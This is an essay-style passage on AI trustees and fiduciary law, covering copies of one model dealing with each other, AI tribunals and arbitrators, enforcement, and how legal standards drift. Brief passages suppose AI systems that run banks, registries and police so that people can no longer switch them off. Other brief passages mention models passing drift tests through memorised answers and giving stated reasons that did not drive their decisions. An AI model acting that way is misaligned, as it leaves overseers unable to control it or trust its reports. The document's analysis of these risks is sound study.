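Under an old legal principle, nobody may judge their own case. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a ruling that Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, had made in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares. The judges didn't believe the shares had influenced him, but they thought a court must also look impartial. In 1999 the Lords extended the principle beyond financial interests. They reheard the extradition case of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, because one of the judges had been a director of a charity connected with Amnesty International, which had taken part in the proceedings.

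An AI trustee that owns no shares and gains nothing from the sale may still be a poor judge of its own decision, because it would be checking that decision with the reasoning that produced it. Greed is only one reason for the principle that no one should judge their own cause. Another is that people are bad at finding their own mistakes. The *Pinochet* case also makes it hard to argue that the trustee has no cause of its own, because an AI trustee deciding whether copies of its model may deal with each other has a closer connection to that question than the judge in *Pinochet* had to his.

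A better reply is that all trustees judge their own cause at first. The uncle had to decide whether a sale was disloyal long before any court could. An AI trustee that makes thousands of decisions a day can't refer them all to somebody else. The law has also made exceptions for necessity. In *Dimes*, the appeal couldn't go ahead without an order that Lord Cottenham had signed, and the judges accepted his signature because nobody else could have given it. That supports letting the AI trustee decide provisionally when there is no time to ask, but not making its answer final if someone else is available.

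#### A separate AI tribunal

An AI tribunal could hear the niece's case within minutes for almost nothing, so beneficiaries with small claims could afford to complain. It could publish reasons for every decision, and GPT-5's performance on the Kansas and Nebraska accident suggests that the tribunal might apply its earlier rulings more consistently than human judges do.

A tribunal's main weakness is that its members might make the same mistakes. Suppose each member is wrong about a certain kind of question 20% of the time. If the members err independently and the majority decides, a tribunal of three is wrong about 10% of the time, and a tribunal of nine about 2%. If all nine are copies of one model, they make the same errors, so the tribunal is still wrong 20% of the time. If the members err together on half the questions and independently on the other half, a tribunal of nine is wrong about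 11% of the time, and adding more members can't bring this below 10%.

Using models from different companies would help, but perhaps less than one might expect, because they learn from much of the same text. In the war-crimes appeal described earlier, the other leading models that Posner and Saran tried followed the precedent, as GPT-4o did, while human judges often had not. An appeal from one model to a similar one may therefore correct few errors.

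If Hart is right, the two-copies question has no correct answer for the tribunal to find. Nine copies would then be making one choice and counting it nine times. That choice might be good, but relying on it would be close to letting the developer decide.

#### Human arbitrators

Arbitration already settles disputes with limited involvement from judges, and AI now does part of the work. On 3 November 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that rely only on documents. Both parties have to opt in. The association trained the system on its own construction awards, according to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says it used more than 1,500 of them.

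Despite its name, the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator leaves the final decision to a human. According to the association's description, *AI Arbitrator*, the system summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties correct the summaries. The system then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary, and issues. The association reports savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. In June 2026 it repeated, in *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, that the human remains responsible for the result.

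The parties never see the AI's draft or its analysis of the issues, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the award or just signed it. Aceris Law, another firm, notes that the association's assurances of fairness have had little outside scrutiny. Aceris also reported plans to expand in 2026 to insurance disputes and disputes between health insurers and providers, but the association's description still covers only construction.

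On 22 April 2026, in *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the Quebec Superior Court found that an arbitrator had improperly delegated his decision to AI and annulled his award. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) recounts the case. A group of clinics had claimed 1,225,000 Canadian dollars from a public health authority, and in August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late. Every legal authority in his award was fictitious. He said that he had written the reasoning himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting references, which he didn't check. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, no state court seems to have annulled an award drafted by AI before.

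The judge compared AI to a law clerk, who may help with the work but may not be responsible for the decision. French law allows only natural persons to act as arbitrators. The Quebec ruling also shows how much arbitration relies on courts. The clinics could have the award annulled only because of how the arbitrator had made it, not because of legal errors, and without a court they would have had no remedy for either.

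Another problem with arbitration is that the niece never agreed to it, and American states differ on whether a trust document can commit her to it. But her dispute suits a documents-only process better than most in one respect. Fiduciary cases often depend on what a trustee knew or intended, and a tribunal has to hear witnesses to find out. Here, most of the evidence about the two copies' negotiation would be their messages and logs.

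#### Citizen panels

Ordinary people could also build up their own precedents. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed a way to do this and tried its first stages on legal questions that people might ask an AI system. They collected 33 cases, many from an online forum for legal advice. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which facts would change what they considered a good answer. A language model then wrote variations on each case. For example, the experts thought it mattered whether a games company's advertisers also collected data about its players. The model wrote one version in which the advertisers collected no data, one in which they collected it separately, and one in which they shared it with the company. Members of the public would then rate possible answers to each version.

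Someone could apply the same method to the sale to the dentist. Experts might say that it matters whether the copies share a memory, whether an outsider valued the house, and whether other buyers made offers. A panel would then judge versions of the sale with each fact changed. Its judgments would give later trustees much more guidance than a ruling on one sale. Caputo objects that the experts decide in advance which differences count, and would rather learn that from the public's answers.

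Caputo's proposal draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks people can often agree on the outcome of a case without agreeing on the reason. Two panel members might both vote for an outside valuation, one because the copies are really a single trustee, and the other because any child's house should be valued by an outsider. But the next trustee, who has an outside valuation but no other buyers, won't know which reason to follow.

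*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested whether precedents help people make decisions that match a community's own. Some participants decided whether to keep or remove Reddit comments, and others rated how toxic social media posts were. One group worked from written guidelines. The other saw up to 15 similar past cases, marked those that applied, and had to accept the result those cases pointed to. Chen and Zhang also ran both methods with language models in place of people. The table shows how much more accurate decisions were with precedents than with guidelines, in percentage points.

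| Community or group | People deciding | Language models deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's Coronavirus forum | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| Reddit's Games forum | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| People who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| People who had seen them and been targets | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| Reddit's AmItheAsshole forum | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

In the first four groups, human participants given past cases did better than those given guidelines only when they had to follow the precedents. A panel deciding cases about AI trustees might therefore have to commit to following its earlier decisions, as the House of Lords did until 1966. But in the fifth group, participants did significantly better than those given guidelines only when they were free to depart from the precedents, which is a reason not to rely too much on the other four.

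The experiment measured agreement with decisions that the community had already made. It can't show how well a panel would handle the first sale between two copies, when the panel would have no similar cases to look up. The judgments were also much simpler than those in a trust dispute, and the participants had no money at stake.

#### A legislature or regulator

Pistor and Xu would give fiduciary questions to courts because disloyal acts are hard to describe in advance. But the case where copies of the same model act for both sides is easy to describe now that someone has thought of it. A regulator could require every AI trustee to find out which model the other side uses, and to get an outside valuation if it is the same one. That would settle the question for millions of sales at once, before anyone lost money, and the dentist would know which rule applied to her.

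A regulator can do this only for questions it knows about, and the niece can't make it answer hers. It may also be slow. Japan's legislature took thirteen years to write the Supreme Court's 1968 ruling on conflicted deals into the commercial code. People could rely on the ruling in the meantime, but without courts there would have been no ruling to rely on. Lawmakers are independent of any one trustee, but Delaware passed SB 21 after some companies had considered leaving the state, and AI developers could put similar pressure on a small country.

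### If people can no longer enforce the answer

These candidates all need someone to carry out their decisions. Today, if a court cancels the sale, the land registry changes the owner's name and the bank returns the dentist's money. Both obey because a court can fine them or seize their property. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that the law encourages loyalty by exposing disloyal agents to penalties. An AI system with no property has little to lose, so the threat of penalties influences the company behind it instead.

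Suppose that AI systems run the registry, the bank and the police, and that people have become too dependent on them to switch them off or refuse to work with them. People would then have lost their bargaining power. A human panel could still rule that the house belongs to the niece, but the ruling would take effect only if the AI systems cooperated. A legislature's decision would depend on their cooperation just as an AI tribunal's would.

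It would still matter who had the authority to decide. An AI system that carried out every clear duty would obey a clear instruction to follow a particular tribunal's rulings, even if nobody could force it to. People can write that instruction in advance, even though they can't write the answers. For example, the niece's trust document could say that if another copy of the trustee's model represents the buyer, the trustee must ask a named panel and do what it decides. That instruction is much closer to a rule than to a standard like "act loyally."

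The rule also has gaps. The dentist's agent might be a newer version of the model, or the same version after an estate agency had trained it further on house sales, and the trust document wouldn't specify whether either counts as a copy. If the trustee alone decides what counts, it also decides which questions the panel hears. Someone else, such as the niece's parents or a public official, therefore has to be able to refer a sale to the panel. They can do so only if the trustee tells them which model the buyer used, so the duty to account would have to include telling them.

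The panel would also depend on the trustee for its facts. If a human panel couldn't read the two copies' logs without an AI system's help, it would need a system with no connection to the sale. Otherwise the trustee's summary of the negotiation would largely determine the decision, even though the panel was nominally independent.

### Waiting for an answer

Until somebody decides, the AI trustee could choose the option that is easiest to undo. It could rent out the house, or sell it to a buyer whose agent uses a different model. Fiduciary law already uses reversibility to some extent, because a conflicted sale often stands unless the beneficiary asks to cancel it. But the niece may not be able to cancel the sale if the dentist bought in good faith, and a dentist who knows she could take the house back in four years will pay less for it.

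Whether waiting makes sense depends partly on the cost. Let *q* be the chance that the panel will eventually forbid the sale, *L* the niece's loss if a forbidden sale has already gone through and nobody can undo it, and *c* the cost of waiting. Waiting is worthwhile if

*q* × *L* > *c*

If *q* is 20% and *L* is £30,000, she should be willing to lose up to £6,000 by waiting. A leaking roof that does £1,000 of damage a month would reach that limit in six months.

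Turning away buyers who use the same model can cost the trust little when there are plenty of others. Suppose five people want the house, the most each would pay is equally likely to be anything from £380,000 to £420,000, and the trust gets the highest of these amounts. On average it gets about £413,000. If the trustee refuses two of the five because their agents are copies, the average falls to £410,000. But if the dentist is the only buyer, refusing her means no sale. The cost also grows with the model's popularity, since the trustee would have to refuse most of the market if most buyers used it.

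The choice that is easiest for the trust to reverse may do the niece harm that can't be undone. If she needs the money for a course that starts in September, keeping the house until the following spring delays her by a year. A trustee who lets property decay because a legal question is open may breach the duty of prudence while trying to comply with the duty of loyalty.

Waiting also benefits anyone who prefers the current arrangement. A tenant who is a friend of the family, for example, might want the panel to meet later. A time limit would help, after which the trustee could sell with an outside valuation and a written record of its reasons. Somebody would have to set that limit before the question arose, and guess how long the sale of a house with a bad roof could be delayed.

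## How the standards would drift

Suppose a panel decides that an AI trustee may sell a house to a buyer represented by a copy of itself, as long as an outsider has valued the house. Other AI trustees then apply the ruling to thousands of sales, and each has to decide what counts as a copy and how thorough a valuation must be. After some years, their answers may change what the duty of loyalty requires. Drift is this kind of change, which no authorised body decided on.

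Delaware's SB 21 changed the law on controlling shareholders overnight, but it wasn't drift, because a legislature with the authority to make the change made it. Other changes are harder to classify. Imagine that courts today expect trustees to review a trust's investments every two years, and that by 2060 AI trustees review them every minute. Whether this is drift depends on the comparison:

- Compared with the decided cases, it is drift, and so is any other departure from them, including an improvement.
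- Compared with the purpose of the duty, which is to keep the beneficiary's money safe and productive, it is probably progress. A standard can also fail this comparison by staying the same. But people have to agree on the purpose, and lawyers don't agree on the purpose of loyalty.
- Compared with what authorised bodies have decided, it depends on whether they left the timing to trustees. Finding out requires a dated record of who decided what.

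This report defines drift using the last comparison. Comparing a standard with its purpose still matters, because trustees can follow a standard exactly as its authors left it long after it has stopped helping beneficiaries.

### How prudent investment froze

The duty of prudence drifted after the South Sea Bubble, a speculative boom in London shares, burst in 1720. The English Court of Chancery settled on a list of investments it presumed proper for trustees. *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2017) describes such lists as favouring government bonds and first mortgages and tending to exclude company shares.

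Massachusetts took a different approach in 1830. A man named McLean had left $50,000 in trust to support his wife. The trustees held shares in manufacturing companies, and the shares lost value. Harvard College and a hospital, which were to receive the money after her death, wanted the trustees to make up the loss. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court refused in *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory*. The judges pointed out that government credit and land titles could fail too: "Do what you will, the capital is at hazard." They said a trustee should observe "how men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs" when they invest for the long term instead of speculating.

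This test allows for change. If prudent people invest differently in fifty years, trustees may too, without any court changing the test's wording.

But similar words led to the opposite result in the New York Court of Appeals' *King v Talbot* (1869). Charles King had left $15,000 to each of his children, and his executors put some of the money into canal, railroad and bank shares. Judge Woodruff also measured trustees by how prudent men of discretion and intelligence handle "their own like affairs". He accepted that very prudent men bought shares, but thought they could take risks with their own money that a trustee couldn't take with a child's. Buying shares put the money under other people's control, and the company never had to pay it back, so he held that the executors should not have bought them. The facts also differed, since McLean had expressly allowed his trustees to buy shares.

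Until the early 1940s, most American states made trustees choose investments from a list set by statute. The American Bankers Association then promoted a model law based on *Amory*, and most states adopted this "prudent man rule" by the middle of the century. The rule should have given trustees much more freedom, but courts turned the results of earlier cases into new restrictions on whole classes of investment.

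Gordon (1987), in *The Puzzling Persistence of the Constrained Prudent Man Rule*, blames much of this on one scholar, Austin Scott, who wrote the leading treatise on trusts. Scott was also the reporter, or lead drafter, of the first two Restatements of Trusts, which summarize case law and are not binding, though American courts often follow them. He replaced *Amory*'s prudent person investing his own money with a more cautious one looking after somebody else's. He also listed investments that trustees should normally avoid, including second mortgages, shares in new companies, and bonds selling at a deep discount.

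By the 1970s, financial economists had adopted modern portfolio theory, which holds that the risk of an investment depends on what else the investor owns. Shares in an umbrella maker are risky by themselves but less so alongside shares in a suntan lotion maker, because one company does well when the other does badly. Courts went on judging each investment separately. In *First Alabama Bank v. Martin*, a court held a bank liable for including seventeen publicly traded stocks in a well-diversified fund. The stocks failed the court's safety criteria, and the court paid little attention to the rest of the portfolio.

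Trustees also had an incentive to be too cautious. A beneficiary could rarely sue over an overly cautious portfolio, but a trustee whose shares fell might face a judge who had hindsight. In 1931 a New Jersey court declared that it had been "common knowledge" in August 1929 that a crash was almost sure to come.

Gordon argues that the courts could have escaped these rules without overruling any of the cases Scott based them on. In one, a trustee had put a third of a $3,000 fund into a new railroad. Scott took such cases to mean that new companies were too risky for trustees, but they fit portfolio theory just as well, since a third of the fund is too much to put into any one risky company. In 1890, a Massachusetts court allowed a trustee to put about 20% of a fund into the Union Pacific Railroad and objected only when he added another 15%.

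Few beneficiaries sued, so courts had few chances to modernize the rule. Gordon counted perhaps ten cases after 1965 that seriously considered a trustee's investments, and he explains why with an example. Suppose a more modern rule would be worth $100,000 to a beneficiary and a lawsuit costs $50,000. If lawyers' estimates of the chance of winning range from 35% to 65%, the clients of those who put it above 50% will sue. A respected treatise lowers these estimates and narrows their range. If they fall to between 20% and 30%, nobody sues, and the lack of new decisions makes the treatise look even more secure.

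Legislation finally changed the standard. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, adopted a "prudent investor rule" based on portfolio theory in 1992, and the Uniform Prudent Investor Act followed in 1994. According to The ALI Adviser (2017), a minority of states had already passed similar laws, but no state's courts had adopted the new rule. By 2006 every state had passed such a law.

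Langbein (2007), in *Why Did Trust Law Become Statute Law in the United States?*, thinks case law was bound to change too slowly. Trusts began as a way of passing on land. Their trustees had little to do, and the old law protected families by giving trustees few powers. A trustee managing shares and bonds needs wide powers, which meant discarding much of the old law at once. Judges didn't modernise the investment rules, though Gordon may be right that they could have.

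*Did Reform of Prudent Trust Investment Laws Change Trust Portfolio Allocation?* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2007) compared bank-managed trusts before and after each state's reform, using data from 1986 to 1997. After the reform, trusts held about 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points more of their money in shares. This was a relative increase of 3% to 10%, which implies that the trusts already held nearly half their money in shares. The old rule therefore constrained trustees less than its critics' descriptions suggest, perhaps because many trust documents had opted out of it. The reform still shifted a lot of money, since banks and similar institutions held roughly $1 trillion in such trusts by 2004.

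In their 2017 paper, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found no increase in stock holdings at banks whose average trust was small, which makes sense if small trusts can't bear much risk. They don't claim that holding more stock made beneficiaries better off.

An AI trustee trained on American court opinions in 1985 could have learned the old rule perfectly and invested badly because of it. It might have learned portfolio theory from other texts and concluded, correctly, that courts didn't accept the theory. The reformed rule could become outdated in the same way, since Financial History (2024) argues that trustees now use it to justify ever more diversification, despite growing evidence that this raises fees and hurts performance.

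### Small changes that add up

While prudence stayed too narrow, later courts broadened the rule in *King v Talbot*. Woodruff had ruled on shares bought for a trust that supported children, and said he wasn't prepared to rule out railroad bonds secured by a mortgage on land. In *Goodwin v. Howe* (1881), another New York court wrote that *King* left "no room for doubting" that trustees for children must choose government or real estate securities. The New York Appellate Division (1940) cited *King* for the same limit on trustees in general, unless a statute or the trust document said otherwise. *Legal Investment for Trust Funds*, an older law review article, treats that limit as the New York doctrine. Both courts wrote as though *King* had settled the matter, so neither had to defend broadening the rule.

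A simple model shows how quickly such changes can accumulate. Suppose the original cases require a trustee to review the investments every two years. An AI tribunal decides each new dispute by copying the interval from its previous ruling, and makes a small random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 years, or about five weeks. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation after *n* rulings is

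0.1 × √*n*

After 100 rulings the standard deviation is one year, so the interval has about a one in three chance of being shorter than one year or longer than three. If the tribunal instead derives every ruling directly from the original cases, the standard deviation stays at 0.1 years however many disputes it hears.

Now suppose the errors favour trustees by an average of 0.02 years, or about a week, perhaps because trustees usually supply the facts or can afford more appeals. The table gives the average interval in years, ± one standard deviation.

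| Number of rulings | Copying the last ruling, no bias | Copying the last ruling, biased | Returning to the original cases, biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 ± 0.1 | 2.02 ± 0.1 | 2.02 ± 0.1 |
| 25 | 2.0 ± 0.5 | 2.5 ± 0.5 | 2.02 ± 0.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 ± 1.0 | 4.0 ± 1.0 | 2.02 ± 0.1 |

The bias would be hard to notice in any single ruling. About 58% of the rulings would lengthen the interval and 42% would shorten it, which could easily look like chance. Yet after 100 rulings, there is about a 98% chance that trustees would have more time than they started with. A court might take decades to decide 100 such disputes, but an AI tribunal could decide them in a morning.

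Copies of one model are unlikely to make independent errors. If every ruling were too lenient by 0.1 years, the errors would add up to ten years over 100 rulings.

However, a tribunal that returned to the original cases would still say two years even if better software made monthly reviews almost free. As a compromise, each ruling could move a tenth of the way back from the last ruling to the original cases. The standard deviation then never rises above about 0.23 years, and the bias adds no more than 0.2 years. But the tribunal would also gradually undo any improvement, so somebody with authority would need the power to change the starting point.

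Human judges make errors and have biases too. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) models appeal judges who want different outcomes. A judge who dislikes a precedent can, with some effort, distinguish it by making the result depend on a further fact. Each judge pulls the law towards his own preferences, but on average the biases cancel out and the law becomes more precise. Gennaioli and Shleifer call this the "Cardozo theorem", after the judge who wrote *Meinhard*.

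The result depends on judges having different views, so if copies of one model decide every dispute, their shared bias won't cancel out. It also depends on how judges change the law. In a separate paper, Gennaioli and Shleifer found that when judges overrule precedents instead of distinguishing them, the law becomes unstable and rarely converges on efficient rules.

Evidence from real courts gives only limited support to the optimistic version. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) followed 461 American state appeal decisions on construction disputes between 1970 and 2005, all concerning the economic loss rule, which generally stops people from using tort law to recover purely financial losses. The law didn't settle anywhere, and different states moved in different directions. The study covers only one rule over 35 years, and the law might converge more slowly,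 or more fully in other areas.

Disagreement between states has some advantages, though. While New York barred trustees from buying shares, people could see in Massachusetts what happened when trustees were allowed to buy them. If one model applied the same version of prudence everywhere, there would be no neighbouring state to compare it with.

The duty of prudence has an additional problem, because courts partly measure it by what other investors do. In *Chase v. Pevear* (1981), a Massachusetts court excused a trustee for buying some risky shares, including those of the railroad Penn Central, mainly because many other financial institutions had held them. If AI systems manage most of the world's money, an AI trustee that applies this test will mostly be comparing itself with other AI systems. They could become more reckless together, and each would still meet the standard.

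### A new version of the model

Updating an AI trustee can change a standard without any ruling. Suppose a bank replaces its AI trustee with a newer version because the new one is better at tax returns. The old version would have had a surveyor value the niece's house, while the new one would accept three online estimates. Both were given the same cases. Nobody decided to relax the duty, and there is no judgment for a lawyer to find and criticise. By contrast, when the House of Lords changed its approach to precedent in 1966, it announced the change.

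No published test seems to have put the same fiduciary disputes to successive versions of a current model. Total accuracy wouldn't be enough to measure drift, as the scores of Nay's two best models, 73% and 78%, roughly illustrate. Those scores could mean that the newer model got another 5% of the answers right and the rest stayed the same. They could also mean that the two models made entirely different mistakes, in which case 49% of the answers would have changed between right and wrong.

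*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found this pattern when it tested models on the same questions about legal documents in different formats. Qwen-3.5-9B changed 15 of 90 answers between two formats. Eight changes corrected a mistake and seven introduced one, so its score rose by only one answer. Across ten models and three comparisons of formats, corrections and new mistakes occurred together in 22 of 30 cases. The models were unchanged in these comparisons, and a new version could plausibly change more answers.

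Some changes in a model's answers are random. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked leading models which side should win in 500 hard questions drawn from real cases. Even on settings meant to make answers as repeatable as possible, the models sometimes answered the same question differently. If a model gives its less common answer to each question 10% of the time, two runs of the same version will disagree on about 18% of questions, so an 18% difference between two versions might be entirely random. A tester therefore has to ask each version every question many times and compare how often the versions give each answer.

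The wording of the test questions has to vary too. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) gave 15 models 138 scenarios about the ordinary meaning of words, phrasing each question in nine ways. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both possible answers across the nine phrasings. A combination counted even if only one of the nine answers differed, so this doesn't mean the models were guessing. But a tester who used only one wording could mistake a model's reaction to the phrasing for a change in the standard.

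Models can also apply the wrong period's law. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), nine model configurations scored above 70% on cases governed by a new version of a statute and below 25% on those governed by the old one. Models from the newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families also did worse on the old law. This matters for trusts because they can last for generations. The prudent investor laws generally applied only to decisions made after they passed, so a court should judge a trustee's 1985 purchase by the old rule, not by a standard that didn't exist when he bought.

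### Learning from its own opinions

AI systems already help write arbitration awards, and their mistakes can enter the legal record. A system trained on the Quebec arbitrator's award but not on the ruling that annulled it would learn from cases that never happened. Without courts, AI systems would write most new opinions, and later systems would train on them.

One possible result is model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) traces the idea to Shumailov and colleagues, who studied what happens when each generation of a model learns from the output of the previous one. In their simplest example, each model fits a bell curve to data drawn from the previous model's curve, and the curve eventually narrows to a single point.

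Suppose opinions about how strict a duty should be follow a bell curve, and each generation learns from 100 opinions from the previous one. On average, the variance among those 100 is 1% smaller than the variance of the curve they came from. If every generation copies what it sees, about 37% of the original variance is left after 100 generations. Unusual opinions disappear much faster than the rest. Opinions more than two original standard deviations from the average start out as 4.6% of the total, and by then would fall to about 0.1% even if the average stayed the same.

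Unusual legal opinions can be valuable, as Lord Upjohn's dissent in *Boardman* turned out to be. A system trained on generations of its own opinions might never produce one like it.

Keeping the original data is a fairly simple way to limit the damage. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models deteriorate when AI-written data replaces the original data, but not when developers add the new data to the original. In the paper's mathematical analysis, the error grows with every generation if the original data is replaced, but stays below a fixed limit if it is kept.

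Later researchers disagree about how much protection this gives. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, some have found that collapse persists even with a mixture of real and AI-written data, or that accumulating data only delays it, and fresh human data may be needed in every generation. Adding AI opinions also dilutes the human ones. If a corpus starts with 10 million human opinions and AI tribunals add 10 million a year, only 9% of it is human after ten years. Developers could give the human opinions extra weight, but if courts have closed, those opinions are all old. A citizen panel's decisions could provide new ones.

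Developers often train models successfully on AI-written data when they can check it first, for example by running code or verifying a mathematical proof. No program can check whether a ruling on loyalty was right, so a tribunal's mistakes would be much harder to filter out of the training data.

### Law that can't change

Keeping the original opinions and giving them extra weight makes the opposite problem, stagnation, worse. In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019), Rebecca Crootof warned that turning legal rules and procedures into algorithms gives them a new kind of permanence. Common-law judges already tend to follow past decisions, and she feared that courts combining human and machine judgment would let the law stagnate. One of her examples was a reported Estonian plan for an AI system to decide claims of up to €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge.

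Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and have institutions pursue them for millions of years. An AI tribunal's standards wouldn't have to drift, because its operators could store the original model and keep using it to decide new disputes.

Such a long period is hard to take seriously for a fiduciary standard, but the damage can start within decades. If trustees had stored a perfect copy of Scott in 1960 and consulted it ever since, they would still be avoiding shares in new companies. The copy could know every case as well as Scott did and still give advice that a modern investor would find absurd.

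Gordon's lawsuit arithmetic suggests that lock-in could happen even without a stored model. A widely used AI system would influence lawsuits much as Scott's treatise did. If every beneficiary asks the same system about her chances of winning and is told 20%, nobody brings the case that might have changed the rule.

Drift and lock-in can also occur together. A tribunal may refuse to reconsider the two-year interval in its official statement of the law while gradually accepting longer gaps in its rulings. Beneficiaries would then lose the old protection without gaining a better rule.

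### Checking for drift

Testers could write a fixed set of cases and run every new version of the AI trustee on it before release. Some cases, such as a trustee secretly buying trust property, would have settled answers. Others would be close calls, and for these the testers would record how often each version found a breach. They would repeat every case in several wordings and list each changed answer instead of reporting only a total.

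The set of test cases would have to be fairly large. If an update changes the result in 1% of disputes, there is a 13% chance that 200 randomly chosen test cases include none of them. With 500 cases, the chance falls below 1%. The testers should also keep some cases secret, because a model that has seen the answers in training may pass the test while behaving differently on other cases.

Such a test can detect change, but not whether the change is drift. Testers who wrote their cases in 1960 would have marked a trustee wrong for buying discounted bonds as part of a balanced portfolio. Every answer therefore needs a date and a source, and an authorised body must be able to replace it so that the test doesn't keep the standard from changing.

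Published reasons would help people judge the changes a test finds. Gordon could reinterpret the nineteenth-century cases because the judges had recorded how much of each fund the trustee had put into the risky investment. If they had written only "speculative", nobody could have shown that the cases fitted portfolio theory. AI tribunals could record far more detail and note which earlier ruling each decision relied on, so readers could follow a chain like the one from *King* to the 1940 decision. But a model's stated reasons may not have produced its answer. A reviewer could test them by changing the fact that supposedly decided the case and seeing whether the result changes.

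The standard would still need periodic review, whoever carried it out. It would make more sense to schedule reviews by the number of rulings than by the calendar, or to hold one whenever the test cases show a large enough change. In the earlier example, the random error and the bias each reach half a year after 25 rulings, which might take a human court ten years and an AI tribunal ten minutes. Reviewers should compare the latest rulings with the original cases as well as with last year's, because a bias of one week per ruling is almost invisible from one ruling to the next.

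The two revisions of the Restatement of Trusts show how much depends on the reviewers. Scott led both the 1935 original and the 1959 revision, and their sections on investment were almost identical. The 1992 revision had a different reporter and drew on two decades of criticism from economists and lawyers. It adopted a rule that contradicted most of the case law, and state legislatures then gave that rule legal force. If human reviewers relied on the current AI trustee to explain what prudence means, they would probably change little, as in 1959.
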